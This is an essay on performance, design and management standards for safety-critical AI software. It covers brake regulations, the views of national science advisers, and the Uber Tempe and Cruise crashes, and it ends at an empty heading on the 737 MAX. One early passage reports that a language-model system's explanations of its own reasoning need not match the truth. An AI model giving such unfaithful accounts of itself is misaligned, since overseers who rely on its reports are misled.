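# Binding standards for the behaviour of AI software in systems that affect safety: the case for them and how regulators have set them

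## What is a behavioural standard, and who can set one?

A behavioural standard is a rule that sets what a product must do or achieve in use and leaves its maker to work out how. Lawyers and economists mostly call it a performance standard. For example, the US government's *Standard No. 135; Light vehicle brake systems* (eCFR) requires a car travelling at 100 km/h to stop within 70 metres. Governments have also written behavioural standards for factory emissions, air bags and the caps on aspirin bottles. Artificial intelligence (AI) now drives cars and reads medical scans, which raises the question of whether similar rules should govern its behaviour.

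Software is safety-affecting if its failure, or a bad decision it produces, can injure people or damage their health. Whether it can depends more on how the software is used than on its code. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, suggest asking what is the worst the AI could cause. A film recommender could lead customers to cancel a subscription, while a robot car delivering pizza near a college campus could run somebody over.

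How much the software does by itself also matters. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) distinguish software that only advises a person from fully autonomous software, which makes a decision and carries it out without human approval. They also warn that people who review a machine's recommendations may at some point stop judging them and simply approve them. A program that only flags suspicious scans can therefore still hurt a patient.

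### How learned software differs from hand-written code

In hand-written software, a programmer spells out each rule, such as releasing the pressure on a brake if a sensor shows that its wheel is locked. An inspector or accident investigator can read that rule. For most current AI, engineers instead set up a neural network of millions or billions of simple computing units and choose a formula (the loss function) that scores how far the network's answers are from the right ones. A training program then adjusts the units, using a very large collection of examples, until the score improves. Small choices along the way can have large effects, and Coglianese and Crum mention even how the data are shuffled and divided into training and test sets. The result is a very long list of numbers, with no written rule for recognising a pedestrian that an inspector could look up.

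Asking the software for its reasons is of limited help. A system built on a language model will produce a plausible explanation on request, but Reed and colleagues point out that the explanation has no necessary connection with the truth.

Learned software can also fail on inputs that its training examples covered badly, and such inputs are common on roads and in hospitals. One night in Arizona in 2018, a self-driving car's software detected a woman crossing the street 5.6 seconds before the car hit and killed her. The software never reached a stable classification of her as a cyclist, a pedestrian or an unknown object, or a stable prediction of whether her path would meet the car's. The human monitor, who was supposed to take over in such a case, was allegedly watching television on her phone. Coglianese and Crum, who draw on the US accident investigators' report, think that an outside reviewer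 of the company's plans might have asked for more testing at night.

Updates are a further difficulty, because a test result applies only to the version of the software that was tested. In *Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI)*, a 2023 response to a UK government consultation, the National Engineering Policy Centre, a partnership of 43 engineering organisations, distinguishes "locked" systems, which run on fixed algorithms, from systems that keep learning from new data after release. Systems that keep learning may behave unexpectedly, and their makers cannot always supply evidence for every situation the systems could meet. Locking a system solves only part of the problem, because its maker will still release new versions, and retraining a network to fix one mistake can change behaviour that the engineers did not intend to change.

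### Three kinds of rule for one set of brakes

Regulators have three main ways to write a safety rule, and car brakes have attracted all of them.

A *design standard* prescribes particular components, materials or methods. The American brake standard requires a foot control for the main brakes. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 13-H* (2023), the United Nations rule on car brakes that the European Union and other countries apply, bans asbestos from brake linings. An inspector can easily check compliance with such rules by looking at the part or sending it to a laboratory.

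The 70-metre limit is a *behavioural standard*. For test speeds below 100 km/h, the eCFR text gives a formula, with speed V in kilometres per hour and stopping distance S in metres:

S ≤ 0.10V + 0.0060V²

At 100 km/h the formula gives 10 + 60 = 70 metres. The first term allows about a third of a second for the brakes to build up force. The second is the distance a car covers while slowing at a steady 6.43 metres per second squared, roughly two-thirds of the acceleration of gravity. The UN rule uses the same formula and the same deceleration, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. A stopping-distance limit means little without a test procedure, and the American standard has a long one. It covers the temperature of the brakes, the force on the pedal (at most 500 newtons), the slope and grip of the road, and how long a wheel may lock. A behavioural standard can also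 cover how a system performs after part of it fails. The American one allows a car 85 metres to stop after an electrical fault in the anti-lock system, and 168 metres after one hydraulic circuit has failed.

A *management standard* requires a company to have and follow processes for finding and reducing risk. Annex 8 of the UN rule, on complex electronic systems that control the brakes, is almost purely a management standard. It covers the design process and what the maker must disclose, but "does not specify the performance criteria". The maker must explain what the system does, name the methods and tools used to develop its software, and analyse how the car will behave after each relevant fault. The approval authority can then simulate a fault and check whether the car reacts as the maker predicted.

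One regulation thus contains all three kinds, as is common. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, quotes a 2003 paper by Coglianese and two co-authors that places design and behavioural standards at opposite ends of a spectrum, with most real rules in between.

The difference shows when the technology changes. A car without a driver doesn't need a brake pedal, but as of August 2026 the American standard still required a foot control. Automotive Testing Technology International, a trade magazine, describes a proposal to amend the standard for automated vehicles without manual controls. The amendment would remove the requirement for a control in the cabin but leave the stopping distances unchanged.

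But the stopping-distance rule measures from the moment when force reaches the brake control, so it doesn't test whether the driver, human or otherwise, brakes in time. A car can pass every test in the brake standard and still run somebody over because its software never applied the brakes. In Arizona the software had 5.6 seconds, and by the rule's formula a car that only just complies can stop from 100 km/h in under five.

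### Which kind suits which problem

The best-known account of when to use each kind of rule is *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, and David Lazer, a political scientist. It describes any company as planning, then acting, then producing results, some of which affect the public. A management standard regulates the planning, a design standard the actions, and a behavioural standard the results. Which kind will work depends on two conditions.

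Which kind of standard works best depends on two conditions. The first is whether government can measure the results accurately at low cost. If it can, a behavioural standard is workable, and usually cheaper for everyone than a design standard, because each firm can look for the least expensive way to comply. The second is whether the firms are similar and their technology is stable. If so, the regulator can find one good method and require every firm to use it. Where results are hard to measure and firms differ, neither approach works well, and the best remaining option is to make firms manage the risk themselves under supervision. This was the case in meat processing, where inspectors checked carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria, and processing methods kept changing. From 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required each plant to list its own hazards, find the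 points where it could control them, set a limit for each point and keep records.

American policy leans towards behavioural standards. Since the early 1990s a presidential order has told federal agencies to specify performance objectives whenever feasible, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*. But Coglianese writes in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* (2017) that the superiority of such standards "remains largely theoretical", and he cites three cases where they fell short. Volkswagen evaded an American emissions limit for seven years by cheating. Air bags that passed a test with dummies the size of an average man put children and smaller adults at risk. The first child-resistant bottles were so hard to open that frustrated adults left the caps off, which increased the danger of poisoning. The air bags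 and bottles had passed their tests, but the tests required too little.

Coglianese and Crum argue that AI should be regulated like the meat plants. They say AI tools differ too much in purpose and construction, and change too fast, for a regulator to fix either their design or their results in advance, so companies should have to run a continuous process for finding and controlling risks. In a footnote, they make an exception for AI that has a narrow, well-defined task or is part of a larger machine. An AI-assisted brake, they write, can presumably still be required to pass the ordinary brake test. That exception covers much of the software that can physically hurt people. Automated driving and scan reading fall somewhere in between, because their tasks are far better defined than a chatbot's, but the situations that can arise are far more varied than an emergency stop on a dry track.

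Management standards also have a weakness, which Reed and colleagues describe in their criticism of the process rules in the European Union's AI Act. A regulator can confirm that a company ran tests, completed the documents and reported incidents without ever judging whether the product is safe. Compliance helps only to the extent that the regulator guessed correctly which processes would prevent harm. This seems a good reason to add behavioural requirements wherever behaviour can be measured, and Coglianese and Crum accept that management and behavioural requirements can work together.

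Some rules state only the final goal, such as not injuring anyone. In a presentation on regulatory design, Coglianese classifies these as general duties and distinguishes them from narrower targets, such as a stopping distance. Both concern results, but a general duty contains no number for an engineer to test against.

### Writing, binding and checking

Who writes a rule, whether it is binding, and who checks compliance are three separate questions. Arguments about AI regulation often treat them as a single choice between government rules and company promises.

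A company, a standards body, a regulator or a legislature can write a behavioural standard. Standards bodies are organisations, many of them private, in which committees of specialists draft technical documents. These documents are voluntary until a law adopts them, as laws often do. The American brake standard incorporates a method for measuring road grip from ASTM, a private standards body, and a 1976 document on electric-vehicle batteries that SAE, an engineers' association, had titled a "recommended practice". The European Union also uses harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. These are voluntary, but a company that follows them is presumed to comply with the law. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) describes such standards as playing a key role in the Act's design.

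Rules of the same kind can also be either binding or voluntary. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) compares a section of the US Clean Air Act with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's own programme. Both aim to change how chemical firms manage risk internally. The Clean Air Act section is law, while Responsible Care is self-regulation, in which companies or their associations write, apply and police their own rules.

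The brake rules show the two main official procedures for checking compliance. Under *type approval*, a public authority approves a design before anyone may sell it. The UNECE rule requires the maker to hand over drawings and a list of brake components and to submit a representative car for testing. If the car meets the requirements, the authority grants approval, and every car of that type carries a mark with the number of the approving country. Under *self-certification*, the maker declares that its product meets the government's rule, and the regulator checks afterwards. *Light Vehicle Brake Systems*, a guide from the trade association NTEA, explains that American vehicle makers certify their own compliance. Both systems use the same stopping-distance formula.

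Paid auditors can also check compliance, under both voluntary and binding schemes. ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard for organisations that develop or use AI, is voluntary, but a company that wants a certificate must let an outside body audit it.

| Scheme | Who writes the rule | Does it bind? | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own safety policy | The company | No | The company |
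| ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI | International standards bodies | No | An outside auditor, if the company wants a certificate |
| US brake standard | Federal regulator | Yes | The maker; the regulator afterwards |
| UN Regulation No 13-H | Governments, through a UN body | Yes, where a country applies it | A public authority, before sale |
| Massachusetts law on toxic chemicals | State legislature | Yes | A planner with state authorisation |

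Coglianese and Lazer report that the Massachusetts law requires firms to draw up a plan for using fewer toxic chemicals and to have it certified, but not to carry it out. A management standard can therefore be binding without requiring firms to do what they have planned.

Whether a regulator can do the checking depends partly on its staff. The National Engineering Policy Centre found that regulators lacked understanding of machine learning and were competing with industry for a small pool of specialists. Type approval needs these specialists most, because the authority has to judge the product before it goes on sale. Type approval also assumes that the product won't change. The UN brake rule deals with updates by requiring a new version label whenever a software change alters a function that the regulation covers. The maker of a brake controller with hand-written code can usually tell when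 that has happened, but someone has to test a retrained network to find out.

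## What have national science advisers argued?

Many governments employ a chief scientific adviser, a senior scientist who advises ministers but has no power to make or enforce rules. Mark Walport, who held the British post until 2017, told MPs at the Science and Technology Committee's hearing *Government Office for Science Annual Report 2015-16* (2017) that the job was to act as a "transmission mechanism" between science and government. He added that his office likes to have a "customer" in government for each piece of work. Ministers chose some of the questions addressed in the advice below.

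Walport, Patrick Vallance and Angela McLean in Britain, Alan Finkel in Australia and John Holdren in the United States have advised on how to regulate AI. All five wanted outside rules of some kind. They disagreed about which uses need binding rules and how soon, and none drew up a behavioural standard for software that drives a car or reads scans.

### Walport on outcomes and accountability

Walport made his fullest statement in *Artificial intelligence*, a 2016 Government Office for Science report that grew out of a seminar at the British Academy. Most of its examples concern decisions about people, such as who gets a university place or which districts the police patrol. It contains almost nothing about physical injury, so applying its argument to a robot car goes further than Walport did there.

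Walport saw several problems with making companies disclose how their software works, a popular remedy for opaque software. Understanding the disclosure takes technical skill. Firms may have commercial or security reasons for secrecy, and people who learn which factors an algorithm uses may change their behaviour to suit it. Most fundamentally, disclosed code does not show that the company used it for a particular decision, or that it behaves in the field as its programmers expect. The Government Office for Science report argues that an inspector learns more by watching the algorithm work on real data, and more still by studying it together with the people around it, because their behaviour produces the next round of data. For example, police officers' habits shape the arrest figures used to train software for predicting crime.

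Walport suggested that trying to understand specific decisions "may be less productive" than looking at outcomes and at the process behind them, and that asking whether a system achieves a desirable end "might be as important" as understanding its technicalities. The case for looking at outcomes is the reasoning behind a behavioural standard, and the case for looking at process fits a management standard. Walport used neither term and did not choose between the two kinds of standard.

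He was firmer about who should answer for harm. He argued that lines of accountability had to be clear, and that it might be necessary to make a chief executive or another senior person ultimately responsible for an algorithm's decisions. He thought public trust was unlikely to last without something of this kind. Liability insurance might then become a condition of using AI in sensitive fields. Existing negligence law offered little guidance, according to the Government Office for Science report. A court might ask whether the software acted as a reasonable professional would have, but software modelled on professional practice could pass that test by default, and in some cases nobody would be able to tell that anything had gone wrong.

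Putting a person in charge of each decision does not settle the matter either. Walport observed that an official who never questions the machine's advice provides no oversight, but that questioning it may make the official look reckless, especially if the result is bad. That would help explain the automatic approval that Reed and colleagues warn about.

In a 2017 WIRED article, Walport argued that only humans can be accountable, but that strict liability for programmers, which would make them pay for harm even if they had been careful, might deter all development. He compared code that keeps learning to a drug, which regulators continue to monitor after doctors begin prescribing it, and argued that such code needs continuing regulation too. He also held that government has a duty to protect people's health, wellbeing and security.

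The drug comparison supports monitoring after release, but it is inexact because the software may change after approval, while a tablet keeps the composition it had in the trials. Medical regulators have had to work out how to handle such changes.

Walport's other model was the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility treatment and embryo research in Britain. Mary Warnock's committee of inquiry reported on these subjects in 1984, and the law that the HFEA oversees dates from 1990, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Regulate to innovate*. The Government Office for Science report presents the Warnock inquiry as a much-cited example of public dialogue. The inquiry gave the public's moral views a central place, which helped create an institution that kept public acceptance while research continued. A former HFEA member recommended the authority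 to the House of Lords because its group of leading scientists follows developments around the world and reports them to a committee that considers the legal and ethical implications (Parallel Parliament, *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Debate*, 2023).

The HFEA is a limited model for AI because it oversees only one field. AI is used in cars, aircraft and medical devices, which already have their own regulators. A single AI authority would have to duplicate their work, take it over, or confine itself to advice.

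The Government Office for Science report lists ideas from other writers and industry groups: certification for people who create algorithms, a code of conduct, clearer liability, an ombudsman, ethical review boards and an agreed method of audit. Walport wrote that none of these was "currently suggested as government policy", but that all deserved further consideration. In October 2016 he co-signed a letter to the prime minister, *Robotics, automation and artificial intelligence (RAAI)* (Walport and Rothwell, 2016). It made three recommendations, on research challenges, test facilities and skills, and none on regulation. MPs went further that autumn, calling for a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence to develop principles for the technology, according to *Back to the future* (2016), a summary by the law firm HSF Kramer.

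### Finkel's spectrum and the Turing Certificate

In *Artificial Intelligence*, a speech in Sydney, Alan Finkel (2018), then Australia's Chief Scientist, described crossing a busy street with only a red light and a white line to protect him. He could trust the drivers, all strangers, to stop because the law, good manners and the consequences of breaking the rules pushed them to. He argued that societies arrange such rules along a spectrum, according to how much harm a behaviour can do. The spectrum runs from manners through codes of conduct, product standards and the regulation of medicine and finance to the criminal law, and finally to the international bans on chemical and biological weapons. He wanted a similar spectrum for AI, from consumer expectations for digital assistants to global governance of weapons that select and kill targets on their own.

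Most of the speech was about the light end, for which Finkel proposed a trustmark called the Turing Certificate, after Alan Turing. Companies would apply for it, and independent auditors would check their products, business processes and continuing compliance. Consumers could favour certified software as they favour Fairtrade coffee, and governments could demand the mark from their suppliers. Finkel wanted auditors to examine the company as well as the product because, he said, an app may be radically different in five weeks, unlike a washing machine.

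Finkel also argued for management standards from his own experience of making a device that is inserted into people's brains. He had expected the international quality standards for manufacturing to be an ordeal, but found that they helped him build a competitive company. He concluded that quality comes from design, not from testing finished goods and rejecting the bad ones.

Yet he wanted the certificate to be voluntary, arguing in a single sentence that mandatory certification for AI "would be cumbersome". He did not estimate its cost. He did insist that outside auditors, not the companies themselves, would do the checking under a voluntary scheme. ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard for AI, is also voluntary and relies on outside auditors.

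A trustmark works by influencing what people buy, which limits what it can do for safety. The pedestrian in Finkel's opening story buys nothing from the companies that made the cars coming towards him, so he cannot reward the careful makers. Finkel ended the speech by imagining a self-driving car on the same street, but he did not say whether it would need more than a trustmark.

The Transport Workers Union called the proposal "miles off", iTnews' *Chief Scientist's 'Turing stamp' for AI blasted* reported. Its national secretary, Tony Sheldon, said that voluntary certification would fail to protect citizens and that profit-driven entrepreneurs should not write the ethical rules by which a machine decides who dies in a crash. The union had wider reasons to want regulation, since it was also campaigning for tighter rules on gig-economy companies ahead of a Labor Party conference. Its objection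 to a voluntary mark is still a good one where bystanders are at risk. Sheldon also claimed that no machine can weigh all the variables and make ethical decisions as a human would. If that is true, it counts against letting cars drive themselves at all, whether the standard is voluntary or binding.

The speech in Sydney had left vague which applications the voluntary system would suit. Two years later, in *AI*, one of his last major speeches on the subject as Chief Scientist, Finkel (2020) emphasised that it would suit only low-risk consumer technologies. He said existing regulatory regimes would "necessarily" cover applications such as medical devices and car manufacturing. He was worried about the gap in lightly regulated uses, such as how social media companies use AI. He did not examine whether the existing regimes for cars and medical devices could cope with software that learns.

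### Holdren's office on adapting existing law

John Holdren, who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, chaired the body that produced the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The report discusses cars and aircraft at some length. It advises regulators to start by working out which risks AI adds to a product and which it removes. If safety rules for the product already exist, regulators should ask whether those rules deal adequately with the risk or need adapting. If the adapted rules would raise costs or delay useful innovation, regulators should look for ways to lighten the burden without making anyone less safe.

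This approach does not need to start with a new, general AI law, though it does not rule one out. Holdren's office had asked for public comments and received 161 responses. According to the National Science and Technology Council, respondents generally thought it was too early for sweeping rules on AI and that agencies should adapt existing rules. Because the respondents chose to take part, their views are weak evidence of what experts as a whole believed.

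On transport, the office came closer than any other adviser to endorsing behavioural standards. It reported with approval that the Department of Transportation was developing performance-based rules, which would allow more uses as evidence of safe operation built up. A rule on small drones, in force from August 2016, illustrates this gradual approach. It allowed commercial flights by drones under 55 pounds, but only in daylight, no higher than 400 feet, within sight of a licensed operator and never over people. The aviation regulator planned to relax these limits as experience showed how to do so safely. However, the limits are operating conditions, which reduce the harm that a drone can do if it flies badly but do not set a standard for how well it must fly.

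Driving is harder to put into a rule because, according to the National Science and Technology Council, the task has no concise description. Obeying every traffic law is not enough, because a skilled driver will cross a double yellow line to avoid an accident or pass a double-parked vehicle. Such situations are rare, but deaths are rare too, at about one for every 100 million miles driven in the United States, so a system has to handle a great many rare cases correctly. Airlines shared incident data across their industry, but the car industry had no comparable system, and the council recommended that the Department of Transportation work with companies to share more.

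The report also warns about tests that measure only an average. A program for captioning photographs labelled some dark-skinned faces "gorilla", although tests had shown that it was accurate on a high percentage of all photographs. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told one of the office's workshops that the best protection was a long list of bad outcomes and a specialised test for each. A behavioural standard that requires only an overall accuracy of, say, 99 per cent can likewise permit the most serious mistakes.

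To do any of this, an agency needs people who understand the technology. The National Science and Technology Council therefore recommended that agencies have senior technical experts with "seats at the table" when they set policy, and that they exchange staff with universities and other organisations. It also said that a system "cannot and should not be deployed" if practitioners cannot achieve justified confidence that it is safe and controllable, but it did not specify who would prevent deployment.

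Holdren's approach suits AI built into products that regulators already oversee. It helps less with a general-purpose model that one company builds and thousands of others put to different uses. That problem seemed distant in 2016, when Holdren wrote in his covering letter that machines with broad, human-level intelligence were very unlikely within 20 years.

### The later turn in Britain

In a February 2023 letter to the British Chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, Vallance (2023), in *Pro-Innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*, recalled that Hunt had requested advice on regulation that would attract investment and help British businesses expand. Vallance's report on digital technologies followed in March. It relayed a clear message from industry that regulating emerging technologies too early was riskier than regulating them too late, and it recommended that government avoid regulating too early.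 The evidence for this was what companies had told the review, and the report did not compare technologies that governments had regulated early with those they had regulated late.

For AI, Vallance mainly proposed a "sandbox" run jointly by several regulators. Companies could test new products on real consumers for a limited time, under close supervision, with certain rules relaxed and no risk of fines or liability. He named AI-based medical devices among the possible first subjects. Removing the risk of fines and liability is a large concession for a product that can injure people. Vallance asked the sandbox's designers to consider consumer protection, but did not say who would compensate a patient harmed in a trial.

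The review was only partly "light touch", because Vallance wanted more law or clearer standards in two fields where software can hurt people. He urged the government to find parliamentary time for a transport bill that would clarify the rules for self-driving vehicles and other automated transport. He also recommended that government and the Civil Aviation Authority establish an operating standard for drones, to replace a system that relied on operators to prove they were safe. With a common standard, every operator knows in advance what is good enough, so the standard can bind the whole industry and still make it cheaper for a new company to enter.

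Computer Weekly reported that the government accepted the recommendations in full. In February 2025 Vallance, by then a minister, answered a parliamentary question about what ministers were doing to carry them out.

Angela McLean succeeded Vallance as adviser and took over the review. In *Pro-innovation Regulation of Technologies Review*, McLean (2023) asked regulators to prioritise principles and outcomes, and to regulate the applications of a technology rather than the technology itself where they can. She saw no general need for new bodies. She thought regulators should take more risks to support innovation, but without compromising their primary duties on public safety. She also explained that regulators tend to be cautious because they expect blame if an innovation does harm and little credit if it does good.

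She also recommended that the government state in advance what level of risk it considers acceptable, for different kinds of risk and in different sectors. She did not have behavioural standards in mind, but the recommendation is important to them because every stopping distance or permitted error rate involves a judgement about acceptable risk. A regulator with no guidance from ministers has to make that judgement alone, and will probably be cautious.

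On 28 November 2023 McLean gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry, published as the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). A member asked whether people would understand AI systems even if companies disclosed their algorithms and data. McLean replied that many medicines work although nobody knows why, and that there are other ways to make sure they are safe enough and to keep track when something surprising goes wrong. Her point was that a regulator can test a product it does not fully understand, whereas Walport had used drugs to argue for monitoring software after its release.

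When another member, Baroness Harding, asked what the comparison would mean in practice, McLean became more guarded. She said others had "vigorously argued" to her that medicines were a poor model for language models. A new medicine is tested first in test tubes, then in animals, then in very small numbers of people, and only later in large trials. McLean said AI did not yet have the equivalent of even the early tests, and the government's new AI Safety Institute would have to devise them. For the more catastrophic risks, she said, there was not even an engineer's description of how the present could lead to disaster. She was talking about general-purpose language models, for which failure is harder to define than it is for a car or a scan reader, whose makers can say what counts as a collision or a missed tumour.

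McLean also rejected the idea that a country must choose between regulation and innovation. She told the Communications and Digital Committee that regulation creates a "terrific environment" for innovators if it is clear, rapid, well informed, proportionate and preferably stable. Her argument depends mostly on those conditions, and she gave no figures to support it. One of the conditions depends on regulators' staff. McLean agreed that regulators might need more money and skills, and suggested secondments to and from the companies they regulate. The committee's chair objected that this could leave regulators too close to industry. McLean acknowledged the risk, but thought the shortage of qualified people was serious enough to justify finding ways to manage that risk.

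### Common ground and differences

All five advisers thought that regulation should depend on what a system is used for. Even Walport, who wrote least about particular products, told GovInsider in *Britain's Science Chief on what we don't know about AI* that the question about any technology is how one uses it, for what purpose and in what context. All five also saw a lack of expertise as a constraint. Finkel estimated that there were about 22,000 AI experts with doctoral-level training worldwide in 2018, and said they were so expensive to employ that universities and public agencies found it very hard to keep them.

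Walport and Finkel were also both concerned that a human should answer for what a machine does. In his 2020 speech, Finkel endorsed a "Golden Rule" from Michael Pezzullo, a senior Australian official, that no AI system should take away a person's right, privilege or entitlement unless the decision can be traced to an accountable human. The rule applies to official decisions about people's rights and does not cover questions such as how a car should brake.

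The advisers differed most over timing and institutions. Vallance feared that early rules would stifle new industries, while Finkel thought the greater danger was that, without rules, the conduct of careless developers would lead to a ban. Walport was open to a new body like the HFEA, but Holdren's office and McLean preferred to work through existing regulators.

Finkel, Holdren's office and Vallance disagree less than they first appear to about whether standards should be compulsory. Finkel's voluntary certificate was for low-risk consumer products, and Vallance warned about early regulation in the same report in which he asked for a transport bill. When they discussed cars, drones or medical devices, all three assumed or recommended some kind of official rule. None of them said how well the software would have to perform.

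## Why not leave safety to the companies?

The science advisers mostly took the need for official rules for granted. The economic argument for such rules is that a product can harm people who had no part in its sale, and this argument does not assume that companies are greedy or dishonest. A company and its customer agree on a price, and either can refuse the deal. A pedestrian like the one in Finkel's speech has no such choice, and the price of the car does not reflect the risk to him. Economists call this kind of cost an externality, and a seller who does not have to pay it will tend to spend too little on avoiding it.

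Customers cannot judge safety well. A passenger can tell that a robot taxi brakes harshly, but not whether it would notice somebody crossing an unlit road. Passengers also cannot judge from their own rides which company is safer, because fatal crashes are far too rare. If customers cannot recognise a careful company, it cannot charge them more for its care, but it still has to pay for the extra testing and may launch later than a careless rival. The test results and driving logs that could show how safe a company's cars are belong to the company, which has a reason to publish only the flattering parts.

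Governments have long acted on this reasoning in other industries. *Mission critical*, a 2023 briefing from the Ada Lovelace Institute (a British research body), points to the regulators of medicines, food and aviation, and argues that such regulation helps innovation because people can rely on the products.

### Two companies and a missing rule

Suppose two companies are about to launch robot taxis in the same city, and each must decide whether to test its software thoroughly or lightly. The numbers are invented and in millions of dollars. Each company would earn 50 before the effects of testing are counted. Thorough testing costs 10. If only one company tests lightly, it opens earlier and takes 15 of its rival's earnings. Light testing also causes more crashes, which frighten passengers away from all robot taxis, so each company loses 8 if one of them tests lightly and 16 if both do. The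 table gives one company's profit.

| | Rival tests thoroughly | Rival tests lightly |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests thoroughly | 40 | 17 |
| Company tests lightly | 57 | 34 |

The company earns 17 more by testing lightly than by testing thoroughly, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore test lightly and earn 34 each, although they would have earned 40 each if both had tested thoroughly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising each other to test thoroughly does not solve it, because each company still gains 17 by breaking its promise if nobody can check.

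A rule that binds both companies raises each one's profit by 6, but bystanders gain much more. If their uncompensated injuries cost 30 for each company that tests lightly and 5 for each that tests thoroughly, the rule cuts the total from 60 to 10. The rule has to be enforced, however, and if the regulator catches only half of the companies that break it, the fine must exceed 34 to make breaking it unprofitable.

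The result depends on the numbers chosen for the example. If passengers could recognise the careful company and switched to it, thorough testing might be profitable without any rule. The example shows how two sensible companies can both test too little, but finding out whether companies actually do so requires evidence from real cases.

### Lawsuits and insurance

One alternative is to make companies liable for the harm they do. In the example, light testing saves a company 17 but causes an extra 25 in injuries to bystanders. The company would therefore choose to test thoroughly as long as victims recovered more than 68 per cent of their losses from it. Liability also has an advantage over regulation when technology changes quickly, because no official has to write a test and the company, which knows its system best, decides how to be careful.

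Recovering 68 per cent would be difficult, though. Victims have to show that the software was at fault, which usually requires the company's own records. They may not be able to use the best public account of the accident either, since American law bars the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report in a lawsuit for damages over that accident. A start-up may also do more harm than it has money to pay for. And compensation comes after the injury, so it is a poor substitute for prevention.

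Compulsory insurance, which Walport thought might become a condition of using AI in sensitive fields, would cover damages that a start-up cannot pay. An insurer also has a reason to inspect its clients and charge careless ones more. But insurers set prices largely from past claims, and a new driving system has few. The American average is about one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet with that death rate would be expected to cause a tenth of a death in ten million miles. An insurer cannot tell from a record that short whether the fleet is twice as safe as human drivers or half as safe. It would have to look at the company's tests instead, and would need a standard for judging them.

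### Uber in Tempe: almost nothing was compulsory

In 2018, an Uber test car operating under very light rules killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB investigates accidents and recommends changes, but cannot make rules. In its official account, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), it judged that the probable cause was the human monitor's inattention. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight, and noted that the pedestrian was crossing illegally, away from a crosswalk.

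Uber had removed several protections. The car was a modified Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched this off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors. The previous autumn, Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had no safety division, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management.

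A more basic flaw was that the software's designers had made no provision for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict where she was going.

No federal rule prohibited any of this. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had no standard for automated driving systems. It invited developers to submit a safety self-assessment under 12 headings, but did not require them to do so or publish an evaluation of the assessments it received. By 2019 it had received 16, while 62 developers held permits to test in California, which requires them. Arizona required no application for tests with a person in the car. Switching off the Volvo's emergency braking broke no federal standard, because none required cars to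 have it.

A simple behavioural test would probably have exposed the flaw. Uber could have moved a dummy with a bicycle across an unmarked stretch of road at night to see whether the car stopped. It already used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its human monitors to look out for jaywalkers, whom they met routinely on the road. Uber fixed the problem within about six months, at least in simulation. In a simulation it ran later, its September 2018 software recognised the pedestrian and began braking more than four seconds before the point of impact.

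But the car was a prototype, and developers test prototypes because the technology is not yet good enough. A pass mark meant for finished cars would have kept Uber's car off the road, and probably every other developer's too. The NTSB also thought a standard measure of how well such software perceives its surroundings would be difficult to devise. It recommended that NHTSA make the self-assessments compulsory and evaluate them, including the plans for keeping human monitors attentive. This would be a management standard with an outside check. A competent reviewer would have had good reason to question the use of a single monitor and the disabled automatic braking, but might well have missed the flaw in the software.

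Events after the crash also give self-regulation some support. Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after it, a week before Arizona's governor suspended the company's permission. Testing resumed in December on a short loop in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car and the Volvo's emergency braking left on. By then Uber had also hired experienced safety managers. Arizona had not changed its rules by November 2019. Outside rules can also measure the wrong thing. California requires developers to report how often a human or the system disengages the automated driving. Critics cited by the NTSB objected that a company could improve its figures by leaving the software in control in riskier situations.

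### Cruise: a report with the worst part missing

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems. Under the version in force in 2023, companies had to file a first report within one day and an update on the tenth day. NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a 2024 settlement with General Motors' robot-taxi company Cruise, records a case in which Cruise did not give a full account.

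On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath it. It stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet, at around 7 mph according to Engadget's *GM’s Cruise fined $1.5 million for omitting details*. Cruise left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day reports, and first described it in a report on 3 November.

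Cruise had nevertheless given NHTSA a video of the whole incident before filing the first report. NHTSA stated that it discovered the omission by watching video it had requested from the company. The reporting rule alone did not produce a full account, because Cruise wrote the report itself. NHTSA could catch the omission only because it had video to compare with the report.

Cruise agreed to pay a penalty of $1.5 million and amended four reports on other, less serious crashes. California's response probably cost the company more. The state revoked its licence to carry passengers without a driver, Fortune (2024) reported, and Cruise suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. The risk of losing a permit gives a company a stronger reason to be candid than a fine of that size.

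It is less clear here than in Tempe that a behavioural standard would have prevented the injury. No federal standard covered what an automated car should do after hitting somebody, although "postcrash ADS behavior" had been a heading in NHTSA's voluntary guidance since 2017. A rule that the car must stay where it is until a human has checked around it would have prevented the dragging. But a car should often clear the road after a minor bump, so an official who had not imagined a person trapped underneath might have required it to pull over.

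### The 737 MAX: failure inside a binding regime

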